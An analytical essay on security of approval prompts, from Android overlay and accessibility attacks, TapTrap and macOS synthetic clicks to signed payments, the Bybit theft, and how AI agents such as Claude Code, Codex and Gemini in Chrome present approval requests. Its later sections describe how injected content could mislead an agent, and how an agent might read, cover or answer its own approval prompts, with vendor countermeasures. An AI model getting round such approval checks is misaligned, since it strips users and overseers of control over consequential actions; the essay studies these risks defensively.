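Overlays let an app draw on top of whatever else is on the screen. Messaging apps use them for chat bubbles, night filters use them to tint the display, and some assistive tools use them to add large buttons. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) found that 454 of 4,455 leading apps in Google's Play Store asked for permission to draw overlays.

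Tapjacking, the mobile form of clickjacking, can use an overlay to disguise a permission dialog. The overlay hides which app is asking, or what it is asking for, but lets taps through to the dialog beneath. Android then grants the permission because it receives a genuine touch on the Allow button. Night filters need the same two abilities, since they have to cover the whole screen and let every tap through to the app beneath.

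Google's guidance for developers says that since Android 6, released in 2015, users have had to explicitly grant apps permission to draw overlays. But Fratantonio and colleagues found in 2017 that the Play Store automatically granted this permission to the apps it installed, without telling the user. As far as they could tell, Google did this deliberately, because apps with hundreds of millions of users requested the permission and another prompt would have inconvenienced users.

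### Cloak and Dagger

The other permission in the study lets an app run an accessibility service, which can read what other apps display and press their buttons. These services are meant for people who can't see or touch the screen, and users have to enable them in the phone's settings after reading a warning. Only 24 of the 4,455 apps used one, and none was purely for people with disabilities. Most were apps such as password managers and antivirus tools. Seventeen of the 24 also asked for permission to draw overlays.

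With only the overlay permission, a malicious app can change what the user sees but can't tell how the user has responded, so the false display soon stops matching what the phone should be doing. With only the accessibility permission, the app can press buttons, but the user sees the screens change. With both, it can press buttons and cover up the results.

Fratantonio and colleagues tested this on 20 people at their institution who had some experience of Android. They told participants that the study was checking whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each person used a tutorial app and then logged in to Facebook with a test account, doing each task once under attack and once without, in random order. In the attacked runs, three taps in the tutorial gave the app accessibility access, which it used to install a second app with every permission. The attack later captured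 the test password.

None of the 20 participants suspected an attack. Two noticed glitches during the login, but these came from bugs in the prototype. All the participants then repeated the test knowing that one of the two runs was an attack, and still couldn't tell which. Even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious and let everyone explore the phone, nobody worked out what had happened.

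The study was small and used borrowed phones. With no detections among 20 people, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. But participants knew to look for differences and had a normal run for comparison, unlike real victims. Only two knew what the overlay permission allowed and five others knew what an accessibility service was, so most could not have given informed consent to these permissions even without being deceived.

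Google acknowledged the findings promptly but had no comprehensive fix months later, since most of the problems came from Android's design. The researchers proposed letting developers mark a button or text field as sensitive. Android would keep overlays off the screen, ignore taps if one had been on top in the past few seconds, and refuse synthetic taps. Password managers and similar apps could still show pop-ups, but only in a fixed layout drawn by the system and labeled with the requesting app's name. Android has since added much of this protection, but as separate features that different people have to turn on.

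### Android's defences

| Defence | What it does | Who switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging obscured touches | Tells an app that a touch came through another app's window | The app's developer, who can have such touches discarded |
| Hiding overlays, from Android 12 | Removes other apps' overlays while a sensitive screen is showing | The app's developer |
| Blocking untrusted touches, from Android 12 | Discards most touches that pass through another app's window | The system, for every app |
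| Marking sensitive content | Stops apps that aren't accessibility tools from reading or pressing marked parts of the screen | The app's developer |
| Restricting accessibility services, from Android 17 | Limits them to verified accessibility tools | The user, by turning on Advanced Protection |

Android uses the flag for some of its own screens. According to Fratantonio and colleagues, Google introduced it after another researcher showed that an overlay could cover the warning about accessibility services. Android sets the original flag only if something covers the exact spot the user touches. An overlay that hides the explanation but leaves the button clear doesn't trigger it, much like the covered payment form on the web. Android sets a second flag when part of the window is covered, but developers have to write their own code to act on it, and Google says there are "no default protections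 against this scenario".

Hiding overlays is a better solution because the app no longer has to work out which windows are covering others. Recent versions of Android hide overlays while the system's own permission dialog is open, and since Android 12, released in 2021, other apps can request the same protection. Even a banking app doesn't get it unless its developer knows to request it.

Blocking untrusted touches avoids that weakness. Google's *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)* lists it as enabled for all apps, including those written for older versions. But it applies only to touches that pass through an overlay, so it doesn't block a tap on the button when the overlay covers only the wording.

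It also has exceptions, which Google's *Behavior changes* lists. For example, an app may cover itself, and touches can pass through overlays that are faint enough, which keeps night filters working. Android also trusts some types of window, including those of keyboards and accessibility services, so an app with accessibility access can still draw a window that taps pass through. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced warnings about apps that use this access to keep imperceptible content on the screen. A warning is weaker than a block, but a block would have broken the assistive tools that the exception exists to support.

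### Who may tap for the user

Accessibility access matters more than most permissions because a user who grants it by mistake lets the app answer later prompts itself. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) reports that malware uses this access to send money from banking apps, record keystrokes and grant itself more permissions.

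Google first made accessibility access harder to obtain. It blocked accessibility services for apps installed from outside an app store, and later stopped users from granting this access during a phone call. The second rule targets scammers who talk people through the steps, which protecting the prompt itself would not prevent.

It also gave developers a way to protect particular screens, such as logins or payment confirmations. *Enhancing Android security*, a Google post by Bennet Manuel and Rob Clifford (2025), explains that apps which already discard obscured touches get this protection automatically. Google's guidance dates the feature to Android 16, while the security company Guardsquare dates it to Android 14, perhaps because developers could mark screens for protection before Google tied the marking to touch filtering. An app could evade the restriction by declaring itself an accessibility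 tool, so Google rejects apps that do this falsely from the Play Store and blocks them on users' phones.

Android 17 goes further in Advanced Protection, an optional mode with the system's strictest security settings, by letting only verified accessibility tools use accessibility services. According to The Hacker News (2026), these tools are screen readers and programs for switch, voice or Braille input. Google excludes password managers, launchers and antivirus apps, which were among the main users of accessibility access in the 2017 count. It also excludes automation tools and assistants, so a third-party agent that taps through an accessibility service can't work in this mode.

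Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reports that automation tools and customised home screens lose functions as a result. The loss seems acceptable for people who chose the strictest mode but would be hard to impose on everyone. Many of these apps needed only one narrow ability but requested control of the whole phone because it was available. Android has had a separate autofill system for password managers since 2017. More substitutes of that kind would make a general restriction easier to accept.

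### TapTrap

All the overlay defences check for something on top of the prompt. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) showed that a prompt can be invisible to the user with nothing on top of it. The attack abuses the animation Android plays when one screen replaces another, so that the real prompt is in front and receives the user's taps but is transparent. In the version TU Wien Informatics describes, people believe they are still playing a simple game.

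The malicious app needs no permissions, not even the one for overlays. It can trick a user into granting camera access or even erasing the phone. Beer and colleagues examined 99,705 apps from the Play Store and judged 76.3% of them vulnerable. They found no sign that any app in the collection was using the technique. Each of the 20 participants in their user study failed to notice at least one version of the attack.

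Browser makers were the first to fix TapTrap. The notes in its GitHub repository list fixes in Firefox 136 and Chrome 135, both released in spring 2025. According to TU Wien, GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had also fixed it. These changes did not protect other apps on ordinary Android phones.

Google seems to have fixed TapTrap in Android itself in December 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in Android 13 to 16 that can lead users to grant permissions unknowingly. The entry doesn't mention TapTrap, but the faulty code handles screen transitions, and the timing fits. Google's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) lists a fix. Google later withdrew several other fixes from the bulletin because they were incomplete, but this one remained after the March 2026 revision. Phones whose makers have not delivered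 the December 2025 update or a later one presumably remain exposed.

A fix in Android itself should also protect the 76,000 apps without any work from their developers. But it would close only one route to an invisible prompt, and there may be others. Android's defences depend on Google having anticipated the cause. A phone version of InContext's screen comparison would reject a tap on a transparent prompt whatever the cause.

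### Synthetic clicks on the Mac

Security researcher Patrick Wardle spent several years finding ways for Mac software to answer prompts meant for people. In 2017 he showed that a malicious program could approve access to the keychain, where macOS stores passwords, with a synthetic click. Apple responded that October by making the prompt ask for the user's password, which stops a program that can click but doesn't know the password. This fix has the same drawback as UAC's password prompts.

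Apple had also begun to ignore synthetic clicks on its security prompts. In *The Mouse Is Mightier than the Sword*, a talk at the DEF CON conference in August 2018, Wardle demonstrated a gap in this filter that he had found through a mistake in his own code. The gap let a program approve requests, including those for access to the user's location and contacts, with clicks that macOS treated as a person's. The next version of macOS, Mojave, came out the following month and required the user's approval before a program could send clicks to other programs.

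In June 2019 Wardle reported that Mojave exempted a list of older applications so that they would keep working. macOS didn't check these applications thoroughly enough to notice tampering, so a malicious program could use an exemption meant for a trusted one. Windows 7's exemptions from UAC prompts had a similar flaw.

### When the person needs the software

Blocking every synthetic tap would be simple, but it would shut out some users. Someone who can't use their hands might answer a permission prompt by voice or with a single switch, and software then produces the tap. If the phone rejected that tap, they couldn't give an app access to the camera without someone else's help. Microsoft added UIAccess to Windows for the same reason.

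A tap alone doesn't show whether software is carrying out a person's decision or making its own. Android therefore checks what kind of app is tapping, and macOS asks the user to approve particular programs. Because both systems decide in advance whether to trust a program, they work well against an unknown game that tries to press buttons, but less well against a trusted tool under someone else's influence. Agents are hard to handle this way because a disabled person may well want one to operate the phone, and injected content may influence it while it does.

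Suppose the request to email the weekly report goes to an app on the user's Android phone. The developer should hide overlays and mark the approval screen as sensitive, so that accessibility tools are the only other programs that can press Allow. The screen should also ignore taps until the user has had time to see the request. Someone using voice control could still approve the email, but so could any program that had obtained the same privileges as the voice control tool.

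Asking for a fingerprint would stop most of those programs, since software can't press a finger to the sensor. But some people can't use a fingerprint reader, and their alternative is usually a PIN, which a malicious accessibility service might capture or enter. The approval app could let users choose among several methods, although its security would then depend partly on which method an attacker could get it to accept. Keeping the agent's own software off the phone would remove the most likely source of a forged answer without taking assistive tools away from anyone.

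### How the iPhone avoids overlays

Codename One, a company that makes tools for app developers, explains that its overlay protection has no effect on the iPhone because iOS doesn't let one app draw a window over another. Ordinary apps can't press buttons in other apps either. Apple builds the screen reader, voice control and switch control into the system itself.

This removes most of the problem but gives users less choice. Unlike an Android user, an iPhone user who dislikes the built-in screen reader can't install another company's, and messaging apps can't float chat bubbles over other apps. Videos can float above other apps, but the system controls the window. Fratantonio and colleagues had proposed much the same arrangement for pop-ups on Android.

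An iPhone app can still draw a fake password prompt inside its own window. In 2017 the developer Felix Krause demonstrated a convincing copy of Apple's account password prompt.

iOS also lets the requesting app write part of the real prompt. Apple requires developers to supply a sentence explaining why they want the camera or the user's location, and the system displays it above the buttons. Android's permission dialog has no such sentence, and Chromium's prompts don't allow one either. Apple has some protection against a misleading explanation, since its reviewers can read the sentence before the app reaches the store. An agent writes its explanation moments before it acts, so nobody can review the wording in advance.

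## Showing the user exactly what will be authorised

In May 2025 Apple fixed a flaw in macOS that could put the wrong app's name in a genuine permission prompt. A user who thought they were letting Voice Memos use the microphone might be giving access to a malicious app. Noah Gregory, who found the flaw, explains in *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* that up to three apps could be involved: one that triggered the prompt, one that the prompt named, and one that received the permission. macOS took the name and the recipient from separate parts of the same request and didn't check that they matched.

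The defences against overlays and synthetic clicks don't help here. macOS drew the prompt itself, nothing covered it, and a real person clicked Allow.

Mistakes could also be hard to find afterwards. Gregory found that if the permission was for controlling other apps, it didn't appear in System Settings, where users normally review and withdraw their consent. Gregory suggested that security software could use a new macOS feature to tell people which app they had really approved. That notice would come after the click, but it would be based on the permission macOS had recorded.

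Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.5* (2025) credits Gregory and describes the risk only as an app being able to "access sensitive user data", without mentioning the false name. Apple updated the two previous versions of macOS on the same day but left the flaw in both, and later confirmed to Gregory that it would not fix either version.

An approval prompt needs two properties to avoid this kind of failure. Faithful display means that trusted code derives what the user sees from the action itself. Binding means that the approval authorises only that exact action. A system can have one without the other. If a phone correctly shows a payment of €500 but the bank would accept the approval for any payment, binding is missing. Display fails if the approval is valid for only one payment but the screen describes a different one. The Mac flaw was a failure of display. A prompt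 with both properties still needs a trusted path, because malware that can press the button can approve the action even when the text is accurate.

### Signed documents that change

Researchers who work on digital signatures call the combined goal "what you see is what you sign". A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the signature no longer matches. The signature is therefore bound very strongly to the file, but the signer reads an on-screen page that other software produced from that file.

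In *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) showed how much this difference can matter. Their university was planning to use digital signatures on expense forms. An employee would send a form to a manager, who would sign it and pass it to the office that issued the cheques. A dishonest employee might create a form that displayed modest sums to the manager and large ones to the cheque office. The file would be the same for both, so the signature would still be valid, and the office would pay an amount the manager had never seen.

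The researchers made documents that changed in this way in Word, Excel, PDF and HTML email. What a document displayed could depend on the date, the reader's software, the reader's actions, or material stored elsewhere that the author could still edit after the document was signed. Signing tools that treated documents like any other file did not detect the changes, and neither did a product built into Microsoft Office. One of Adobe's two kinds of signature resisted the attempts well, and a Canadian product blocked most of them but not those that used macros. The university dropped its plan. These products date from 2002, so the particular tricks may no longer work, but a signature still covers the file rather than what the signer sees on screen.

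The attachment to the weekly report could have the same problem. If the spreadsheet loads figures from another file, the user may approve one set of numbers and the manager may receive another. A more ordinary risk is that the agent edits the spreadsheet after the user approves it by name. Binding the approval to a hash, a short code computed from every byte of the file, would keep the approval from applying to the edited version. It would not detect changes to figures loaded from another file, because the spreadsheet's own bytes stay the same.

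Kain and colleagues considered document formats with no changeable content, signing tools that refuse suspicious documents, signing everything that affects the display, and checking documents in an isolated environment. They weren't fully satisfied with any of these. They hesitated to certify any format as safe because formats had so many features, and they wondered whether people would accept purely static documents. Austria had already tried to address the problem by law, requiring formats with a published specification and excluding "dynamic changes" and "invisibilities".

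Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan ("what you see is what you sign") "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of a file, only one possible representation of them. They are right, so whatever turns the bits into words has to be part of the trusted computing base. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, go further and argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to tell whether anyone has tampered with the machine.

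Their own method directly handles only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. This would limit contracts severely but approval prompts much less, because recipients, a subject line and the names and sizes of attachments fit on a few lines of plain text. Marking any non-ASCII character in an address would also expose some lookalikes, such as a Russian letter in place of a Latin one, though it would annoy people whose contacts have such characters in their real addresses.

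### A payment tied to its amount and payee

European law requires banks to provide both properties for most online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept the code only once. This is called dynamic linking. The bank must also protect the displayed details against tampering throughout authentication.

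Suppose a user owes a builder €500, and the builder's account number is 123456789. The user enters the payment on a laptop infected with malware controlled by an attacker, whose account number is 987654321. The bank sends the payment details it received to the user's phone, which is not infected, and the user approves or refuses the payment there.

| What the malware does | What the phone shows | What happens |
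|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €500 to 123456789 | The user approves and the builder gets the money |
| Changes the account before the bank receives the request | €500 to 987654321 | The thief gets the money if the user approves |
| Changes the account after the user has approved | €500 to 123456789 | The bank refuses because the code is for another account |
| Raises the amount to €5,000 after the user has approved | €500 to 123456789 | The bank refuses because the code is for €500 |
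| Sends the approved payment a second time | Nothing new | The bank refuses because the code has been used |

Binding stops the last three attacks without any effort from the user. It does not stop the attack in the second row, because the approval is tied to the thief's account. Only the user can stop that attack, by noticing that the number is wrong.

The account numbers in this example come from *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (2016), a presentation that also cites an experiment by AlZomai and colleagues. In that experiment, 21% of attacks that significantly changed the account number succeeded because people missed the change. The presentation concludes that checking numbers this way isn't usable, and therefore isn't secure.

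Alternatively, the user can type the account number from the builder's invoice into the trusted device. The malware then never handles the number, and the user has nothing to compare. This suits agents poorly, because people use them partly to avoid entering the details. It might still be reasonable when an agent is about to pay or email someone for the first time.

Under a similar exemption in the regulation, a bank may skip strong authentication for payees on a list that the payer has created, but it must authenticate the payer whenever the payer creates or changes the list. A user could likewise allow an agent to email the manager without asking each time, and the blind copy to a stranger would still trigger a prompt. This seems better than the exemption in Windows 7, which spared certain Microsoft programs from prompts, because it depends on where the money or message is going, and the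 user has chosen that destination. But it doesn't limit what the agent sends, so the manager could still receive a file that the user meant to keep private.

Banks may also skip authentication for payments of up to €30, as long as earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Without a limit like this, a thief could split a large payment into small ones. An agent product that lets small actions through without approval would need a running total for the same reason.

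The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the regulation does not specify how banks should identify the payee, and that an IBAN (an international account number) is one possibility. An IBAN identifies the account exactly, but few users would recognise a payee's. A name is easier to recognise but also easier to fake. A prompt to approve an email should probably show both the contact's name and the full address, with the name taken from the user's own address book.

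When a user approves several payments together, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees. Suppose the batch pays the builder €500, an electrician €300 and a plumber €200. If someone swaps the builder's and the plumber's amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that met only this requirement would still match. The regulation separately requires the bank to protect the amounts from alteration, which ought to prevent the swap. But the example shows why an agent that asks for approval of ten emails at once needs an approval bound to each email in full.

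Many people now bank and approve payments on the same phone, which weakens the protection in the table. The regulation requires banks to reduce this risk by using separate secure environments on the phone and checking for tampering. The regulation may be due for replacement, since the EU is rewriting the payments law behind it. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council of member governments adopted its position on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote.

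Dynamic linking suits payments because the amount and the payee are nearly all that matters, so protocols for payments by agents can use it almost unchanged. An email is harder because any part of it could do harm, including a sentence in the middle. A system can easily bind the approval to the entire email, but the prompt can't give every part the same prominence.

### Hardware wallets and the Bybit theft

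A hardware wallet applies the same idea to cryptocurrency. If the user approves a transaction on the wallet's own screen, the wallet signs it with a key that never leaves the device. Malware on the computer can propose a different payment, but it can't change what the wallet shows or use the signature for anything else.

This works well for simple transfers, where the device shows an amount and a recipient's address. On the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, an address has 40 characters after its prefix, so checking one is at least as tedious as checking a bank account number. Other transactions are instructions to a program on the network, and they can do almost anything, including handing over control of an account. A device that can't interpret the instructions may show only a hash. Approving a transaction from the hash alone is called blind signing.

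The hash is accurate because the device computes it from the transaction it is about to sign, and a different transaction would produce a different hash. But a person can't tell from the hash whether the money is going to the right place. For a display to be useful, trusted code has to compute it from the action and present it in a form the user can read.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft up to that time. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit was making a routine transfer from a wallet kept offline for safety, which required approval from several people. They prepared and reviewed the transfer on a web page run by Safe, a company that makes software for shared wallets.

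Forensic investigators found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. The page showed Bybit's signers the transfer they expected, while their hardware wallets received a different transaction that gave the attackers control of Bybit's wallet. The devices didn't show this transaction in a form the signers could readily understand, so the signers relied on the page. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign.

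Bybit had much of the protection a careful organisation would want. The keys were on separate devices, the signatures were genuine, and each one was bound to exactly one transaction. Bybit also required several people to approve the transaction, but they all read the same false description. More signers would have added little unless at least one of them had an independent way to find out what the transaction did.

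One such way is to compute the expected hash on another computer, with software from another source, and compare it with the hash on the device. This would have revealed that the devices had received something other than the intended transaction. But this check is slow, and the person doing it must trust the second computer and enter the intended transaction there correctly.

The wallet industry's longer-term answer is clear signing, which shows the transaction in ordinary words on the device itself. Ledger, a large hardware wallet maker, was already promoting it before the theft and had proposed a common format for it in 2024. Developers who write programs for the network publish a file that describes how to display each program's instructions, for example which number is an amount and which is a recipient. The wallet uses this file to turn the transaction into a readable summary.

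The wallet now depends on the description being right. A file that labels the fee as the amount would produce a clear but misleading screen, so somebody has to review these files and prevent attackers from substituting their own. If a program has no file, the user still sees only a hash. The device could then refuse to sign, or at least warn the user that it can't show what the transaction will do. That warning might have been enough at Bybit, where everyone expected an ordinary transfer. It would be less useful to someone who signs unfamiliar transactions every day and sees the warning on most of them.

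### Trusted displays on phones and in browsers

In 2018, Google announced Android Protected Confirmation with Android 9, an attempt to put something like a hardware wallet's screen inside an ordinary phone. Early examples of its use included bank transfers and insulin doses. An isolated part of the phone takes control of the display, shows a short message and waits for the user to press a physical button. Secure hardware then signs the message, and the app sends the result to its server. Even malware that controls Android should not be able to change the message or press the button.

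The app writes the message, as with a narrated prompt, but the signature covers the message, so the server can verify exactly what the user read. If a compromised app shows "Pay the builder €500" and then asks the server to pay someone else, the server can detect the mismatch and refuse. This works only if the server can check the wording automatically, which in practice requires a fixed template. An agent's own description of its next action would be much harder to check because the wording could vary so widely.

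Protected Confirmation never became a standard part of Android. It needs hardware support that Google left optional, and few manufacturers apart from Google itself seem to have provided it. An app therefore needs another method for users whose phones lack that support, and few developers will want to add Protected Confirmation for the minority who have it. Apple's secure intent reached far more people, but it protects only the button press, not the message.

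When someone buys from a shop on the web using the W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser opens its own window showing the payee, the amount and the card or account. The buyer confirms, usually with a fingerprint or face scan, and the resulting signature covers those details. The shop's page supplies them, but it can't make the browser show one amount and sign another. The buyer's bank can compare the signed details with the payment it is about to make. The buyer has to trust the browser, which is much larger than the software in a hardware wallet. Support has been limited mainly to Chrome and related browsers, and the design is only for payments.

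Secure Payment Confirmation builds on passkeys, which many people already use to log in to websites. A passkey is a secret key kept on the user's phone or computer. To check that the user is present, the site sends the device a piece of data called a challenge, which the device signs after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. If the site computes the challenge from the details of a particular action, the signature is valid only for that action.

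This provides binding but no faithful display. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, the device signs the challenge without showing it, so the user sees whatever the page shows. The fingerprint request normally shows only the website and the account, so the user couldn't learn from it that the weekly report is also going to a stranger. If an attacker had altered the page, as happened at Bybit, the passkey would produce a valid signature for the wrong action. The first version of the passkey standard had an optional feature for displaying transaction details on the signing device, but browsers didn't adopt it and the next version dropped it.

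What a signature proves also matters if there is a dispute. According to Kodathala and colleagues, anyone with the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed a particular action, but the user saw that action only if the page displayed it accurately. Josang and Alfayyadh similarly worried that tampering with an ordinary computer could make someone liable for a document they never meant to sign. An agent company that keeps signed approvals should be careful about treating them as proof that its users agreed to what happened.

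### What these systems take for granted

Weng identifies two ways in which agents differ from earlier signing systems. First, a person can understand a bank payment or a wallet transaction, at most after a little decoding, whereas an agent's action may be a shell command, a network request or a file change whose effect someone has to work out. The second difference is the narrated prompt, in which the agent describes its own action.

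Both differences are real, though less sharp than Weng suggests. Bybit's signers faced a transaction that needed a lot of decoding, and Kain's dishonest employee wrote the form that the manager was checking. But in both cases the approver could have had a better description without the attacker's help. The manager could have insisted on a plain format with fixed numbers, and a wallet can use a description file written long before the transaction.

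Emails and payments are close to what these systems were built for. The call to the email tool already contains the recipients, subject, text and attachments, and trusted software can copy them into a prompt without needing the agent's reason for sending the message. But if the user asks the agent to tidy up old reports, the agent might propose a long command that moves some files and deletes others. Trusted software can show the command exactly and make sure that nothing else runs. Many users still won't know which files it will delete, and the only explanation they can understand may be the one the agent wrote.

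## How agent approval prompts are drawn and answered today

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the exact command and a plain-language explanation in the same approval prompt. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the explanation is "Run the test suite" and the command under it is "npm test". Users who can read shell commands can check the explanation against the command.

How far users can trust an agent's approval prompt depends on who writes the description of the action, which program draws the prompt, how the user answers it, and whether the agent can read, cover or answer it. Vendors usually document clearly which program draws the prompt and how the user answers, but are vaguer about the other two.

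### Terminals and code editors

Claude Code, the ordinary program around the model, draws the approval prompt, waits for a key press and enforces the permission rules regardless of what the model writes. The command shown in the prompt comes from the tool call. The model presumably writes the accompanying explanation, since no fixed rule could summarise every command a model might produce.

A plain Yes covers one command. In the example, the user can also tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands that begin with "npm test", and this rule still applies in later sessions on the same project. Claude Code offers such an option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. This limit is sensible, but the prompt's wording stays the same even if the agent has since changed what the project's tests do.

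Users can also attach a comment to their answer. If they choose Yes, Claude Code runs the command before passing the comment to the model. If someone approves a clean-up command and adds "but keep the May reports", the comment reaches the model too late to change the command. They would have to choose No instead, which sends the model the comment as the reason for the refusal.

A user's answer can also be misdirected without any attacker. In Claude Code before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file edit discarded the comment and approved such edits for the rest of the session. This is similar to the email that goes out when the user presses Enter in the middle of a document.

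In auto mode, the automated checker replaces most of these prompts. Anthropic has extended this mode further since first making it the default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, except for some organisations that handle health data. Claude Code refuses an action if it asks Anthropic's server to check it and gets no verdict.

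Most of the approval prompts in OpenAI's Codex come from its sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these commands can't use the network or write outside the current project by default, and Codex asks before going beyond either limit. It can also ask before using a connected service, such as a mail account, but this depends on the service labelling its own tools as having side effects. Whether Codex asks before sending an email may therefore depend on how the mail tool's developer labelled it.

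Codex users can also hand approvals to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer sees the exact request and a short transcript, which typically includes the results of earlier tool calls. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's description, but it may read the same injected content that misled the agent.

Both agents also run as extensions inside code editors, where their prompts appear next to the files the agent is working on. The reliability of a prompt in an editor depends on the settings that control when it appears, so several makers protect these settings from the agent. According to Zed's *Tool permissions*, the Zed editor asks about or blocks changes to its own settings folders even when the user has approved everything else. Codex makes its settings folder inside a project read-only. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would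 start a session in auto mode or with the prompts turned off, so a downloaded project can't do either.

### Agents that control the screen

Agents that click and type could in principle answer their own approval prompts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules to prevent this.

When Claude Code controls a Mac's screen, it hides every app the user hasn't approved except the terminal that shows its prompts. It leaves this terminal out of the screenshots it sends to the model so that, in Anthropic's words, "on-screen prompts in your session can't feed back into the model". Leaving the terminal out of screenshots doesn't by itself stop a click from landing on it. A separate rule lets Claude click in terminals but not type in them, which probably covers most of that gap because Claude Code's prompts are mainly designed for the keyboard.

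Pressing Esc anywhere stops Claude. No other program receives the key press, so injected content can't use it to dismiss a dialog. This is a little like a secure attention key, but an ordinary program catches the key instead of the kernel, and the key can only stop the agent.

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer Use* has the plainest rule of this kind. Codex's screen control can't operate terminals or Codex itself, because doing so "could bypass Codex security policies". It also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain whether Codex or macOS enforces the last rule. Both may, since macOS itself filters synthetic clicks on such prompts.

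These rules apply to the agent's screen-control tool. On a Mac, the user first has to let that tool record the screen and control other apps, and macOS doesn't limit this permission to the apps the user later approves. Anthropic's *Computer use safety* acknowledges that there is no sandbox between Claude and those apps. Anthropic's own software has to keep the agent within the approved apps, and a compromised agent with an unrestricted shell might not need the screen-control tool.

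Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which each agent has its own Windows account and works in a separate session, with a limited view of the user's desktop. Windows itself prompts the user to decide whether the agent may use their files, with the choices always, each time or never. Early versions of the preview had no such prompt, and turning the feature on gave agents access to six common folders, including Documents and Pictures.

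Windows writes the question, so an agent can't reword it. One answer covers all six folders, so a user who wants the agent to find the weekly report in Documents also gives it access to Pictures. Windows also asks before an agent uses a connector, which is a link to an app or system tool. The user's answers determine what the agent can reach, but the user wouldn't learn about a blind copy on one email from these questions alone. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could enable it.

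In February, Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) announced a broader plan for Windows to ask before apps use protected data or devices, as phones do, and to let people withdraw permission later. At least more of these prompts would then come from Windows rather than from the software requesting access.

### Browsers and chats

Gemini in Chrome can browse and fill in forms for the user. Some of Gemini's confirmation prompts come from fixed checks, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Chrome compares each site with a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits a site on the list. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model never receives.

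Before sending a message, such as the weekly email, or completing a purchase, however, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or have the user do the next step. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* uses similarly cautious wording. It says that Gemini "aims to ask", and it lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make. Injected content that stops the agent from recognising a consequential action might therefore prevent the prompt from appearing.

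Google adds a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. This model receives only information about the action, and no unfiltered page content. That makes it harder to mislead than a reviewer that reads the whole transcript, but it also has less information for judging the action.

When Gemini needs the user, Chrome shows a notice at the top of the browser, above the line of death. Neither of Google's documents explains who writes the text of the confirmation. For payments, accepting terms and creating accounts, Gemini may ask the user to take over the task. The user then sees the real total on the shop's own page and presses the button there. If the shop is honest, this avoids the false-description problem without a new kind of prompt, though it is less convenient.

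ChatGPT's agent usually asks in the conversation. When OpenAI launched the agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to request permission before consequential actions, so the model decides when to ask and writes the question. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* also mentions a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. Supervision helps only if the user notices a mistake and interrupts the agent, whereas an approval prompt holds the action until the user answers.

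In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the agent pauses on some sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* suggests that users can add their own approval checkpoints through custom instructions. But the model reads those instructions as text, along with any instructions on a web page, and may follow the web page's instead. Permission rules in Claude Code avoid this problem because the program applies them, not the model.

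### Approval by phone

Claude Code can send its approval prompts to a messaging app such as Telegram while keeping the same prompt open in the terminal. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, Claude Code accepts whichever answer comes first and closes the other prompt. The message has a description, a preview of the tool call and a five-letter code. The user replies yes or no with the code, and Claude Code ignores a reply that doesn't match an open request. If a code repeats within a session, Claude Code stops accepting it from the phone, so an answer meant for one action can't approve another.

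The code ties the reply to a request but doesn't identify the person replying. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through the channel can approve actions, and tells developers to check the sender. The relay program also runs on the same computer as the agent, so the phone is a convenient second screen but provides less separation than it seems to. The terminal prompt also remains open as another way to approve.

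According to *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026), a Codex user can pair the computer with the ChatGPT app by scanning a code, then see screenshots and approval prompts on the phone.

| Where the agent asks | Who writes the description | What draws it | How the user answers | Whether the agent can read, cover or answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal | The command comes from the call; the model probably writes the summary | Claude Code | With the keyboard | Screen control can't see the prompt or type in terminals |
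| Codex, terminal or editor | The action comes from the call; the source of any summary is unclear | Codex | In Codex, unless a reviewer agent decides | Screen control can't operate terminals or Codex |
| ChatGPT agent, chat | The model | ChatGPT | In the conversation | The agent reads the chat and chooses when to ask |
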